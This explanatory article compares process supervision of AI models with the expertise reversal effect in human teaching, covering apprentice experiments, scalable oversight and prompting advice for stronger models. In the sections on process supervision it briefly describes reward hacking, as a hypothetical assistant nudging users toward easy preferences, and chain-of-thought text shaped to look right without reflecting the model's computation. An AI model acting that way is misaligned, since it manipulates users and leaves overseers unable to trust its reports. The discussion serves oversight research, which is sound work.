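# Step-by-step supervision of learners who surpass their teachers

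## Guidance, process supervision and what it means to surpass a teacher

Process supervision is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which a person or another model judges each intermediate step of its work, not only the final result as in outcome supervision. Researchers favor it partly because it can make models better at long problems, and partly because it lets people see and influence how a model reaches its answers. Both benefits depend on a supervisor who can tell a good step from a bad one.

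Research on human teaching suggests that close help of this kind can benefit novices but stop helping, or do harm, once they know more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments in which apprentices at first learned a technical task better from worked examples, which show every step of a problem's solution, but learned better without them after more training. Suppose a language model's ten-line mathematical solutions go to a human grader who marks every line right or wrong but could not have written the solutions. The marks taught the model something while it was weak. It is harder to say whether they still do or now hold it back. The experiments do not settle this, because the apprentices never came to know more than their instructors.

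### What a reward can see

Training a language model means changing its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers its behavior depends on. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a reward scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used a simple form of this. Their model wrote 96 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems. The researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right number, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Apart from five sample solutions in the model's instructions, this training used an answer key but no human reasoning.

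One of the resulting model's solutions shows how checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied three by two and correctly got six masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. The answer is right, but the reason given for the second step is nonsense. The table scores this solution beside two invented ones, with 1 for a reward and 0 for none.

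| Solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; two days, so 6 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 1, 0 |

The step rewards can distinguish the first solution from the second, which an outcome reward cannot do, though they treat the second and third alike. Uesato and colleagues chose the mask problem as an especially bad case, but human raters found a wrong step in about a fifth of this model's solutions that reached the correct answer (8% if two raters had to agree, 32% if one was enough).

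To supply step rewards, the same team showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's own attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. People cannot read every attempt a model makes in training, so the researchers used these marks to train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. During reinforcement learning, the first model proposed 96 versions of its next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the first model continued from there.

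Step labels also say where a long piece of work went wrong, which a final result mostly does not. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the difference a formal shape. Suppose a solution has $H$ steps, and let $r_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is valid and 0 if it is not. Under outcome supervision the learner sees the steps themselves and one further number, $R$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under process supervision it sees every $r_t$ as well. Emadi considers tasks in which a single bad step sinks the whole:

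$$R = r_0 \times r_1 \times \dots \times r_{H-1}.$$

If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being valid, the whole chain is valid only about 37% of the time, and a failing mark does not show which step was wrong. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the evidence about an earlier one. The signal from step $t$ shrinks by the factor $\eta^{H-t}$, where $\eta$ is less than 1 and $H-t$ is the number of steps remaining. With $\eta$ at 0.85 and twenty steps remaining, about 4% of the signal is left. The number of attempts a learner needs to judge an early step from final results therefore rises exponentially with the step's distance from the end.

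The mask solution breaks Emadi's assumption, since a bad step in it led to a right answer. Real outcome rewards give little information about which step failed, and this example shows that they can also mislead by sometimes rewarding a solution that contains a failed step.

### Guidance and supervision

Guidance is information that the learner may use before or during a task, such as instructions, hints or worked examples. Supervision, in machine learning, is feedback that changes the learner, such as grades for each step.

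For language models, the line between guidance and training is fairly sharp. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in ordinary language, sorts methods by when the feedback acts. Telling a model in the middle of a task that its third step contains an error may redirect that attempt, but it doesn't change the weights. Training the model on a judgment that one response is better than another does change the weights, and so affects its behavior in every later task. The same sentence of feedback could be used in either way. The line is less clear for people, because an apprentice who studies a worked example remembers it and is therefore also being trained.

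Capable learners often cannot ignore guidance they do not need. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned better from a version with a modern translation and explanatory notes between the lines. Experts did better with the text alone, because they could not help checking the notes against their own interpretations. Training feedback is even harder to ignore, because the update changes the model's weights whether or not the feedback was good. Findings about unnecessary hints therefore do not automatically apply to unnecessary grades, which could be more harmful.

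### Two ways to be advanced

"Expertise" is a slightly misleading word for what the teaching experiments studied. Kalyuga uses it to mean fluency in one narrow class of tasks, and remarks that a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The advanced learners in these experiments knew more than beginners, or more than they had known some weeks before. Their instructors, who had prepared the examples and could mark the tests, still knew more than they did. The examples stopped helping because they had become redundant, though they were still correct.

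A model can be advanced in another sense, by knowing more than its supervisor. The supervisor's grades may then be wrong, and the supervisor may have no way to find out. In a classroom, an instructor can test apprentices at intervals and gradually withdraw guidance as they improve, a practice known as fading. This stops working when the learner knows more than the supervisor, because the supervisor cannot be sure of setting the right test or marking it correctly.

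The worry about AI mostly concerns this second sense, but experiments on step grading have tended to stay near the first. The annotators at DeepMind had a reference solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of harder mathematics, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave graders the correct final answers but not reference solutions. Perhaps some of those graders could not have solved the problems alone, but they still knew something that the model did not.

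A supervisor can still be useful after the learner surpasses them, because following a step is often easier than thinking of it. A grader may keep up for a good while with a model that solves problems better, though how long depends on the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. Anyone who can measure a chip's area and power consumption can reward a good layout, but rewarding the separate design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. Process supervision requires more expertise than rewarding outcomes, so it gets worse first when the supervisor falls behind.

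### What "stops helping" can mean

The mildest meaning is that guidance brings no further gain. Kalyuga describes university students who kept learning journals for a psychology course, some of them with written prompts. The prompts helped at first, but by the second half of the semester both groups were learning equally well. But the students with prompts were less motivated to write and put in less effort. Kalyuga's explanation is that the prompts had become redundant and interfered with the students' tendency to apply writing strategies they already knew.

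A stronger meaning is that the learner ends up less capable than it would have been with less help. The Shakespeare experts are an example. The comparison is always between methods, not with the learner's own past performance, and Kalyuga notes that even where the reversal is complete, experts usually still outperform novices under every method. A strong model held back by step grades could likewise keep improving, but more slowly than it might have, or to a lower final level. Nobody would notice this without training a second model in a different way.

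The remaining meaning concerns the supervisor. Step-by-step supervision of a language model is usually applied to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which people also read to learn what the model is doing. Uesato and colleagues caution that this written reasoning need not represent the computation inside the model. Rewarding steps that look right acts on the text. It may also improve the computation, or it may only make the text more agreeable, which would leave the supervisor with less reliable information than before, even if the model's scores are rising. Experiments that measure students' test scores offer little evidence about this loss of information, so the AI cases need separate evidence about it.

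### Why people want to supervise the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, first stated the safety argument clearly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They claimed little originality and gave Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for anything new. Their model of good process is engineering. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for its deployment, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

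One half of their argument is about tasks where outcomes come too late or not at all. A forecast of a policy's effects over thirty years takes thirty years to score. Outcomes arrive quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation, so outcome supervision will tend to make AI good at those things first. If people want AI to help with long-range planning or AI safety research, they need a way to reward good reasoning before the results are in.

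Process supervision can also discourage reward hacking. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find ways to raise the measure that its designers did not want. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could increase its reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rated each action by itself, an action might still shift their preferences, but the shift would not raise the reward for that action, so training would not favor it.

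Stuhlmüller and Byun did not think that process supervision would win by default. They wrote that training a whole system on the final result can almost always improve performance on any single measure, but that the parts then lose the separate meanings that let people check them. They also conceded that systems trained this way had already outperformed structured ones in image recognition and language processing. This gives developers a reason to abandon a safety method that lowers performance. Lightman and colleagues drew attention because, in mathematics, grading steps raised performance instead.

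All of this assumes that the supervisor can judge the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun answer that a long task can be decomposed into short pieces that each make sense alone, so that a person can assess every piece even if nobody could assess the whole. This works for some tasks, such as reviewing medical trials, where a person can check whether each trial was randomized and whether it studied the right kind of patient. It is much less certain that the reasoning of a model that knows more than its supervisor can be decomposed this way. This uncertainty matters most for tasks whose outcome is never known, where the case for process supervision is strongest, because nothing else will expose a supervisor's mistake.

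### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge unaided. The term's focus has shifted a little, from the supervisor's limited time to the supervisor's limited ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the later sense and describes techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee more capable ones, for instance by giving the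 weaker overseer more computing power or by having strong systems debate each other.

Experiments on this need someone who can tell whether the oversight worked. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model, and the experts check the results only at the end. In a small trial that used existing answer keys in place of the experts, people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided score by up to 36. The result is encouraging for cases where the model outperforms its supervisors but not the experts. Once a model outperforms the experts too, the design has nobody to do the final check.

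Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written code threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using the research protocols for scalable oversight in production.

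## Trade apprentices and worked examples: when guidance began to hinder

In the late 1990s Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller, psychologists at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, began to test whether the best way of teaching a technical subject changes as the learner improves. Most studies of this question compare novices with a separate group of more advanced learners, who may also differ from them in age, schooling or talent. Kalyuga and his colleagues instead followed the same trade apprentices over several weeks, from their first lessons on a topic until they knew it fairly well. These are the most relevant of the human experiments because a language model in training is also a single learner whose teachers must decide, as it improves, whether to keep teaching it the same way.

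### The same apprentices, before and after training

The researchers gave some apprentices more guidance than others while teaching them a topic, then tested everyone and asked how hard the material had been. All the apprentices then went through the same intensive training. After that, the researchers taught and tested them again with more complex tasks from the same topic. Kalyuga explains that the topics had to be narrow enough for people to make clear progress within weeks, but still leave room for harder tasks at each stage.

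In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998) gave some apprentices electrical wiring diagrams with explanations printed inside them and gave others the diagrams alone. Beginners learned far more with the explanations, but this advantage shrank after some training. After more training, the apprentices who saw only the diagrams did better on the tests and rated their material as easier to follow.

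Kalyuga and colleagues (2000), in *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction*, next prepared four versions of a mechanical engineering diagram: one with written text, one with the same text spoken aloud, one with both, and one with neither. Beginners learned better from spoken text than from written text, provided they did not get both at once, and they found the bare diagram hardest to understand. After two training sessions, narration no longer gave any advantage. After one more session, apprentices given the bare diagram did better than those given the narrated one.

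The remaining experiments tested worked examples, mostly with relay circuits. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes, and a switching equation shows which switches must be closed for current to flow. If a lamp has two switches in a row, the equation is $L = A \times B$, because the lamp lights only when both A and B are closed. If the switches are side by side, it is $L = A + B$, where the plus sign means "or". Apprentices given a worked example read how to get from the drawing of a circuit to its equation, while those given a problem had to find the equation from the drawing themselves. In one experiment, the less guided group instead explored by designing their own circuits in an on-screen template and then writing the equations for them.

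To compare results from different tests, Kalyuga uses effect sizes. An effect size, $d$, is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with more guidance} - \text{average with less guidance}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Kalyuga gives effect sizes of 1.67 and −0.44 for the apprentices, where a positive number means that more guidance worked better. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.67 means that the average apprentice in the guided group scored above about 95% of the other group. At −0.44, the average guided apprentice scored below about two thirds of the other group.

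| Comparison | Task | Beginners | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram with text or diagram alone | Operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Diagram with text or diagram alone | Fault finding | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Narrated diagram or diagram alone | Using an engineering diagram | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples or problem solving | Programs for relay circuits | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem solving | Switching equations | −0.26 | −0.75 |
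| Worked examples or exploration | Switching equations | 0.69 | −0.33 |

In the diagram experiments, guidance went from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The results for worked examples are less clear. Apprentices who wrote programs for relay circuits gained much less from worked examples after training, but the examples never became a hindrance. Those who wrote switching equations already knew something about the topic when the experiment began, so worked examples gave them no advantage even then, and later put them at a disadvantage. Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller (2001) summarize this work by saying that examples were best for inexperienced apprentices and that problem solving was better for more experienced ones. By the figures in the table, however, only the relay program group showed the early advantage and only the equation group showed the later disadvantage, so neither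 group went through the whole reversal.

Descriptions of the exploration experiment also differ. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (2001) wrote in their abstract that the advantage of worked examples "disappeared" with training. The later review lists an effect of −0.33 and describes the exploring group as having overtaken the worked-example group. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2017) calls it a full reversal. The comparison included only 17 apprentices, so the data fit either description. If the two groups were about equal in size, a measured effect of −0.33 is compatible with a true effect from roughly −1.3 to 0.6.

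None of the apprentice comparisons involved more than 38 people, so the consistency of the results is better evidence for a real reversal than any single negative number. In all six rows, guidance did worse after training than before, by between half a standard deviation and almost three.

### Why help can become a burden

Sweller and his colleagues explain the reversal with cognitive load theory, which is about how the limits of human memory affect learning. Working memory, where people hold what they are thinking about, has room for only a few new things at a time. Long-term memory has no practical limit. It contains schemas, organized pieces of knowledge that let a person treat many things as one. Chen and colleagues use the equation $x - 3 = 2$ as an example. A beginner must keep several symbols and the relations between them in mind, while somebody who knows algebra sees a single familiar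 object and knows what to do with it.

A beginner given a new circuit and no guidance has no schema for judging which parts matter or what to do first. The beginner tries something, checks whether it worked, and tries something else. This search can fill working memory and leave little room for noticing the general pattern, so the beginner may solve the problem and learn almost nothing from it. A worked example removes the search. In Kalyuga's account, it directs the learner's attention from one step to the next until a schema can do so.

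Once the learner has the schema, a worked example provides guidance that the schema already supplies. The learner still reads each printed step, finds the matching piece of knowledge, and checks that the two agree. A learner who would have solved the problem another way must also reconcile the two methods. This takes up working memory without teaching anything new, so even correct guidance can do harm.

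This explanation depends on learners being unable to skip the help, like the experts who kept checking the notes to Shakespeare. In a set of experiments covered in Kalyuga's review, Alexander Yeung and colleagues tested this by giving readers definitions of difficult words, either printed above each word or collected in a glossary at the end. Fifth graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students did better with the glossary, which they could ignore. Measurements of how long the students spent on the definitions supported the idea that reading unneeded ones had taken effort.

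An experiment by Tamara van Gog and colleagues, as described by Chen and colleagues, is closer to step-by-step supervision. It compared worked examples that only showed the procedure with examples that also gave the reason for every step. At first, the kind of example made no difference. After two practice sessions, students who had started with reasons and then switched to plain examples did better than students who had received reasons throughout, because the explanations became a burden once students had absorbed them.

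### Active reading and motivation

Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) found a similar pattern in reading, but explained it differently. They added explanations to a science text to make the connections between its statements clearer. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller text. Knowledgeable readers did better with the sparse one on questions that involved solving problems or inferring what the text left unsaid. The researchers thought this was because knowledgeable readers have to work out the missing connections themselves, and so understand the subject better.

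On this account guidance does harm by making the task too easy, whereas on the cognitive load account it makes the task harder. Kalyuga points out that in comparable experiments, including the one with wiring diagrams, experienced learners rated the sparse version as less demanding. That favors the cognitive load account, at least for diagrams. But McNamara's knowledgeable readers did better with the fuller text when they only had to reproduce what it said. If the extra sentences had overloaded their memory, their recall should have suffered too. Both explanations may well be right, for different materials.

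Motivation is another possible explanation. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article from the conference organizer Learning and the Brain, draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to direct their own work. Close support makes a novice feel more competent, but it can take away an experienced learner's sense of autonomy. Günter Daniel Rey and Florian Buchwald (2011) examined both the cognitive and the motivational explanation in experiments on gradient descent, a mathematical method for finding the lowest point of a function. Chen and colleagues report that novices learned more when text accompanied an animation of the method, while students who had practiced during the experiment learned more without the text. Overload and boredom could each produce this pattern, so the test scores alone cannot distinguish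 between them.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. Kalyuga accepts that unnecessary load can demotivate learners and so strengthen the effect. *Cognitive Load in Adaptive Multimedia Learning*, a chapter on emotion and memory in computer-based teaching, lists motivation among the subjects that research on the reversal has yet to address.

How far the experiments apply to AI depends on which explanation is correct. If guidance hinders students because they are bored, or because human working memory is small, the effect has no obvious counterpart in a machine. The idea that learners gain from having to work out the connections themselves could apply more widely. Finding out whether language models show the same pattern would require experiments on them.

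### How widely the reversal holds

Sweller's group both developed the theory and ran the apprentice experiments, so results from other researchers are especially valuable. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught circuit analysis to about 180 engineering students at Arizona State University. Some students studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem, while others started with the problem and could consult an example if they needed one. Students with little prior knowledge did better with the example first ($d = 0.33$), and students with more did better with the problem first ($d = -0.37$). Since both groups had the same examples available, making the help optional seems to have been enough for the more knowledgeable students.

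Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined 60 studies in a meta-analysis, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. According to Learning and the Brain, the studies had almost 6,000 participants and yielded 176 effect sizes. Learners with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support ($d = 0.505$), while those with high prior knowledge learned more with low support ($d = -0.428$). These effects are much smaller than most of those for the apprentices and closer to what happens on average.

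The negative average means that high support set advanced learners back. If guidance had merely lost its value as learners advanced, the average would have been near zero. Advanced learners lost almost as much from high support as novices gained, so a teacher who gives a mixed class the same close guidance can expect to help the novices largely at the expense of the advanced learners.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities. Few studies covered primary schools. The humanities may differ because their tasks have fewer fixed procedures, so even an advanced student may lack a complete schema for writing an essay, and a teacher's guidance would not repeat what the student already knows. This explanation can't be tested from the averages alone.

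*Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education* (Chernikova et al., 2020) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies in medical and teacher education. The students were learning to diagnose, for example to identify an illness from a patient's symptoms or a misunderstanding from a pupil's work. Less advanced students benefited more from support with a lot of guidance, while more advanced students benefited more from support that left them in charge, such as pauses to reflect on their own reasoning. This is weaker than a reversal, because close guidance can be less helpful to advanced students without harming them. But it extends the pattern to work in which the evidence is often incomplete and there may be no single correct procedure.

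### Partial reversals, narrow experts and hard material

Many of the individual results that psychologists classify as expertise reversal effects are not reversals. Kalyuga's review includes an experiment in which students learned how a pump works from text with either an animation or a labeled diagram. The animation's advantage fell from 0.92 for students with little knowledge to 0.41 for those with more, so it still helped them. In another experiment, interactive overviews of a text on zoology and ecology had an effect of 1.17 for novices and 0.38 for students who knew the subject better. Several of the review's negative results were too small to be statistically significant.

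Chen and colleagues argue that whether an experiment finds a reversal or only a shrinking benefit depends on how much more its experts know than its novices. If the difference is small, the experts may not have reached the point where guidance turns harmful. This is plausible, and the research with wiring diagrams supports it, since the advantage there shrank before it reversed. But the argument also makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who finds only a partial effect can say that the experts were not expert enough. It would be more useful to predict when the reversal will occur, but that requires measuring expertise independently of the reversal.

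Expertise in Kalyuga's narrow sense can come quickly. In one experiment by Wayne Leahy and Sweller, primary school pupils learned to read a bus timetable, and the same pupils counted as relative experts two weeks later. "Novice" is also a relative term. Tina Seufert studied students with low, middle and high prior knowledge who were learning from scientific text and pictures. The lowest group knew too little to use the help, so Kalyuga treats the middle group as the novices. On that reading, guidance stops helping below a certain level of knowledge as well as above one, because learners must know enough to follow it.

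Studies of experienced professionals are much rarer in this literature, and their results can be hard to interpret. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012), a later review, notes that medical students sometimes remember specific cases better than experienced doctors do. This presumably doesn't make the students better doctors, since an experienced doctor may reach a diagnosis without retaining every detail. A recall test can therefore penalize the skill it is supposed to measure, so how much a reversal in scores reveals depends on how well the test measures that skill.

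The most important exception is difficult material, where guidance can still help students who know more. Hyunjeong Lee and colleagues (2006) taught middle school students how the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas affect one another. A computer simulation showed these quantities as words and numbers, and for some students it added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson dealt with two quantities at a time, the pictures helped students with little knowledge of science ($d = 1.60$) and hindered those with more ($d = -1.39$), one of the largest reversals in Kalyuga's review. When all three quantities changed together, the pictures helped both groups.

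Cognitive load theory can explain this. The load on working memory depends on how many things a learner must keep in mind at once, which varies with the task as well as the learner. The more knowledgeable students could easily handle two quantities, so the pictures were one more thing to process. With three quantities they were overloaded like everyone else, and the pictures were useful again. The central claim of Chen and colleagues' theory is that learning more about a subject has the same effect on memory as making the material simpler. A sufficiently hard problem therefore overloads an expert's working memory, just as an easier one overloads a beginner's.

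Harder tasks complicate any simple rule for withdrawing help. An apprentice who has outgrown worked examples for two-switch circuits might need them again for circuits with twenty relays, so the right amount of guidance might go down, up, and down again during one course. Similarly, an AI model that has outgrown step-by-step help with school mathematics could still benefit from it on research problems, if someone were able to give it.

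### Withdrawing guidance gradually

If worked examples suit beginners and problems suit people who know more, learners need a way to move from one to the other. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, Alexander Renkl and colleagues (2002) proposed removing one step at a time. A learner first studies a complete worked example. The next example leaves out the final step, which the learner has to supply. The one after that leaves out the last two steps, and so on until only the problem is left. They compared this kind of fading with the usual method of alternating complete examples and complete problems, in one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments.

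Fading produced better results on new problems similar to the ones the students had practiced, but the evidence for very different problems was weaker. Removing steps from the end of the solution worked better than removing them from the beginning. A learner who supplies only the last step has already seen how the solution gets there, whereas one who supplies the first step must choose a direction without help. The students also made fewer errors while learning, which seems to be part of why fading worked.

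The best speed for removing worked steps depends on the learner too. In her doctoral dissertation, Jana Reisslein (2005) taught circuit analysis to three groups of first-year engineering students. One group went straight from an introduction to solving problems. A second lost one worked step with each new example (fast fading), and a third lost one with every second example (slow fading). Kalyuga reports that students with little prior knowledge did much better with slow fading than with fast fading ($d = 1.30$). Students with more knowledge did worse with slow fading than with fast fading ($d = -0.47$) or no worked steps ($d = -0.42$).

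A fixed schedule will therefore be too slow for some people and too fast for others. To do better, a teacher has to find out what each learner knows. A long test would take up learning time, so Kalyuga and Sweller (2004) used a quick one, in which students looked briefly at a geometry problem and wrote down their first step toward solving it. Beginners tend to write the next small operation, while students who know the procedure skip steps, sometimes going straight to the answer. Correct first steps scored higher the more steps they skipped. The researchers used these scores to divide 42 high school students into two groups and found the familiar pattern: worked examples were better for the less knowledgeable students ($d = 1.20$) and problem solving was better for the others ($d = -0.36$).

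The test is quick because skipping steps is one of the clearest signs of skill. But the teacher must know what the steps were to tell a student who skipped them from one who guessed.

### Surgical checklists

Surgeons train for years, yet many hospitals have them go through a list of elementary checks at every operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a study of the World Health Organization's checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The team goes through the list's 19 items before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its location on the body, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges and needles afterward. After the hospitals adopted the list, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients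 to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The hospitals had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same period may account for some of the difference. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger rollout in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 100,000 operations in 101 hospitals before checklists were introduced with a similar number afterward. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The large improvement of 2009 did not appear when a whole health system adopted the lists, though a modest benefit remains possible. Lucian Leape, a doctor who studies medical errors, suggested in an accompanying editorial that many teams had ticked the boxes without really performing the checks.

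Neither study found that the checklist made surgery worse, although a simple reading of the expertise reversal effect might predict that it would. This is probably because a checklist is meant to prevent slips, not to teach. Every surgeon knows to operate on the correct knee. Slips are mistakes that people make in things they know how to do, because they are tired, distracted or sure that a colleague has already taken care of it. Expertise does not eliminate slips, and it may encourage some, since experts do routine things without much thought.

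Timing also matters. An apprentice with an annotated diagram has to deal with the annotations while thinking about the circuit. A surgical team goes through the checklist during short pauses, and the checklist doesn't cover how to make an incision. If surgeons had to read a line of instructions on how to hold the scalpel before each movement, the checklist would be much more like a worked example and would probably hinder them in the same way.

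## Written instructions for language models: less detail for stronger models

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it starts work. Developers who build a product on a model also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every request. Both guide the model, as worked examples guide an apprentice, without changing its weights.

Prompts are in one way easier to study than worked examples, because researchers can give a model the same problem with and without instructions as often as they like, while an apprentice can't unread an example. The drawback is that a stronger model is usually a different model, rather than the same learner after some weeks of practice, so it may differ from the weaker one in training as well as ability.

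### The Prompting Inversion

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models of increasing ability on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Sometimes the models received only the question. A plain prompt added a request to think step by step and then state the answer. A constrained prompt described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show all the arithmetic, and label the final answer. Khan expected the rules to stop models from being misled by plausible assumptions.

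| Percentage correct | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Plain prompt | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Constrained prompt | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

The rules seemed to help the two weaker models but hindered GPT-5, which Khan calls the Prompting Inversion. One problem describes a host who needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags and spends $24. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice and answered $18. With the constrained prompt, it took "per invited guest" literally and got the answer right.

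GPT-5 applied the rules too literally. In another problem, a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt, then another 10% off the sale price. GPT-5 correctly answered $27 with the plain prompt, but with the constrained prompt it stopped at the sale price of $30. Its reasoning was that the rules allowed only the numbers given, and the problem did not give the second discount in dollars.

The evidence that the constrained prompt hurts GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helps GPT-4o. Khan ran each problem once, and the gain on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, which could easily be luck. One case that Khan presents as a failure of the plain prompt ends in the right answer. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the constrained prompt and 48 with the plain one, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

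GPT-5 still benefited from some guidance, scoring 2.36 points higher with the plain prompt than with the question alone. The four rules cancelled that gain. The worked examples in the apprentice experiments were correct but had become redundant, whereas the rule against using common sense is bad advice for word problems, which assume that the reader knows what a sale price is. If that rule helped GPT-4o, it was because the model's common sense sometimes caused errors.

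### Asking a model to think step by step

For several years the best-known advice about prompts was to ask the model to think step by step. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on eight models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each instruction. Three of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

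Compared with an instruction to answer at once, the request raised average scores by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3% each and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, and their responses took 20–80% longer.

General ability does not explain these results very well, although they look like guidance losing its value as models improve. GPT-4o mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, gained only 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. The reasoning models gained little because they already did what the instruction asked. Many of the other models also wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so the instruction was partly redundant for them too.

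The request could also make an older model less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. Meincke and colleagues think the extra reasoning varied between attempts and sometimes caused errors on questions that would otherwise have been easy for the model.

### What developers changed in 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic advised developers to write fewer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends describing the result and letting the model choose how to reach it. For a customer service request, a developer might require a decision based on the company's policy and the customer's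 account, without listing which records to inspect in which order. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* makes an exception for products in which the exact steps matter.

For its next model, OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own coding tests. They also cut the amount of text processed by 41–66% and the cost by 33–67%. Vaughan (2026), in *Outcome-First Prompting*, dates OpenAI's advice to July 9, 2026, and tells programmers that long, old-style instructions are "actively degrading" their results.

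That is a stronger conclusion than the figures support. OpenAI calls them directional and advises developers to run their own tests. It does not report how older models performed with the same lean prompts. If they improved just as much, the long prompts had always been bad, and detail did not go from helping to hurting as models got stronger. Part of the change was to remove repetition and simplify tool descriptions, which might help a model of any strength.

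Anthropic's evidence is more informative about the difference between models. According to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its most advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt included an instruction to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was sometimes wrong, since very complex code may need a longer explanation, but Anthropic accepted the tradeoff because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The replacement begins, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code."

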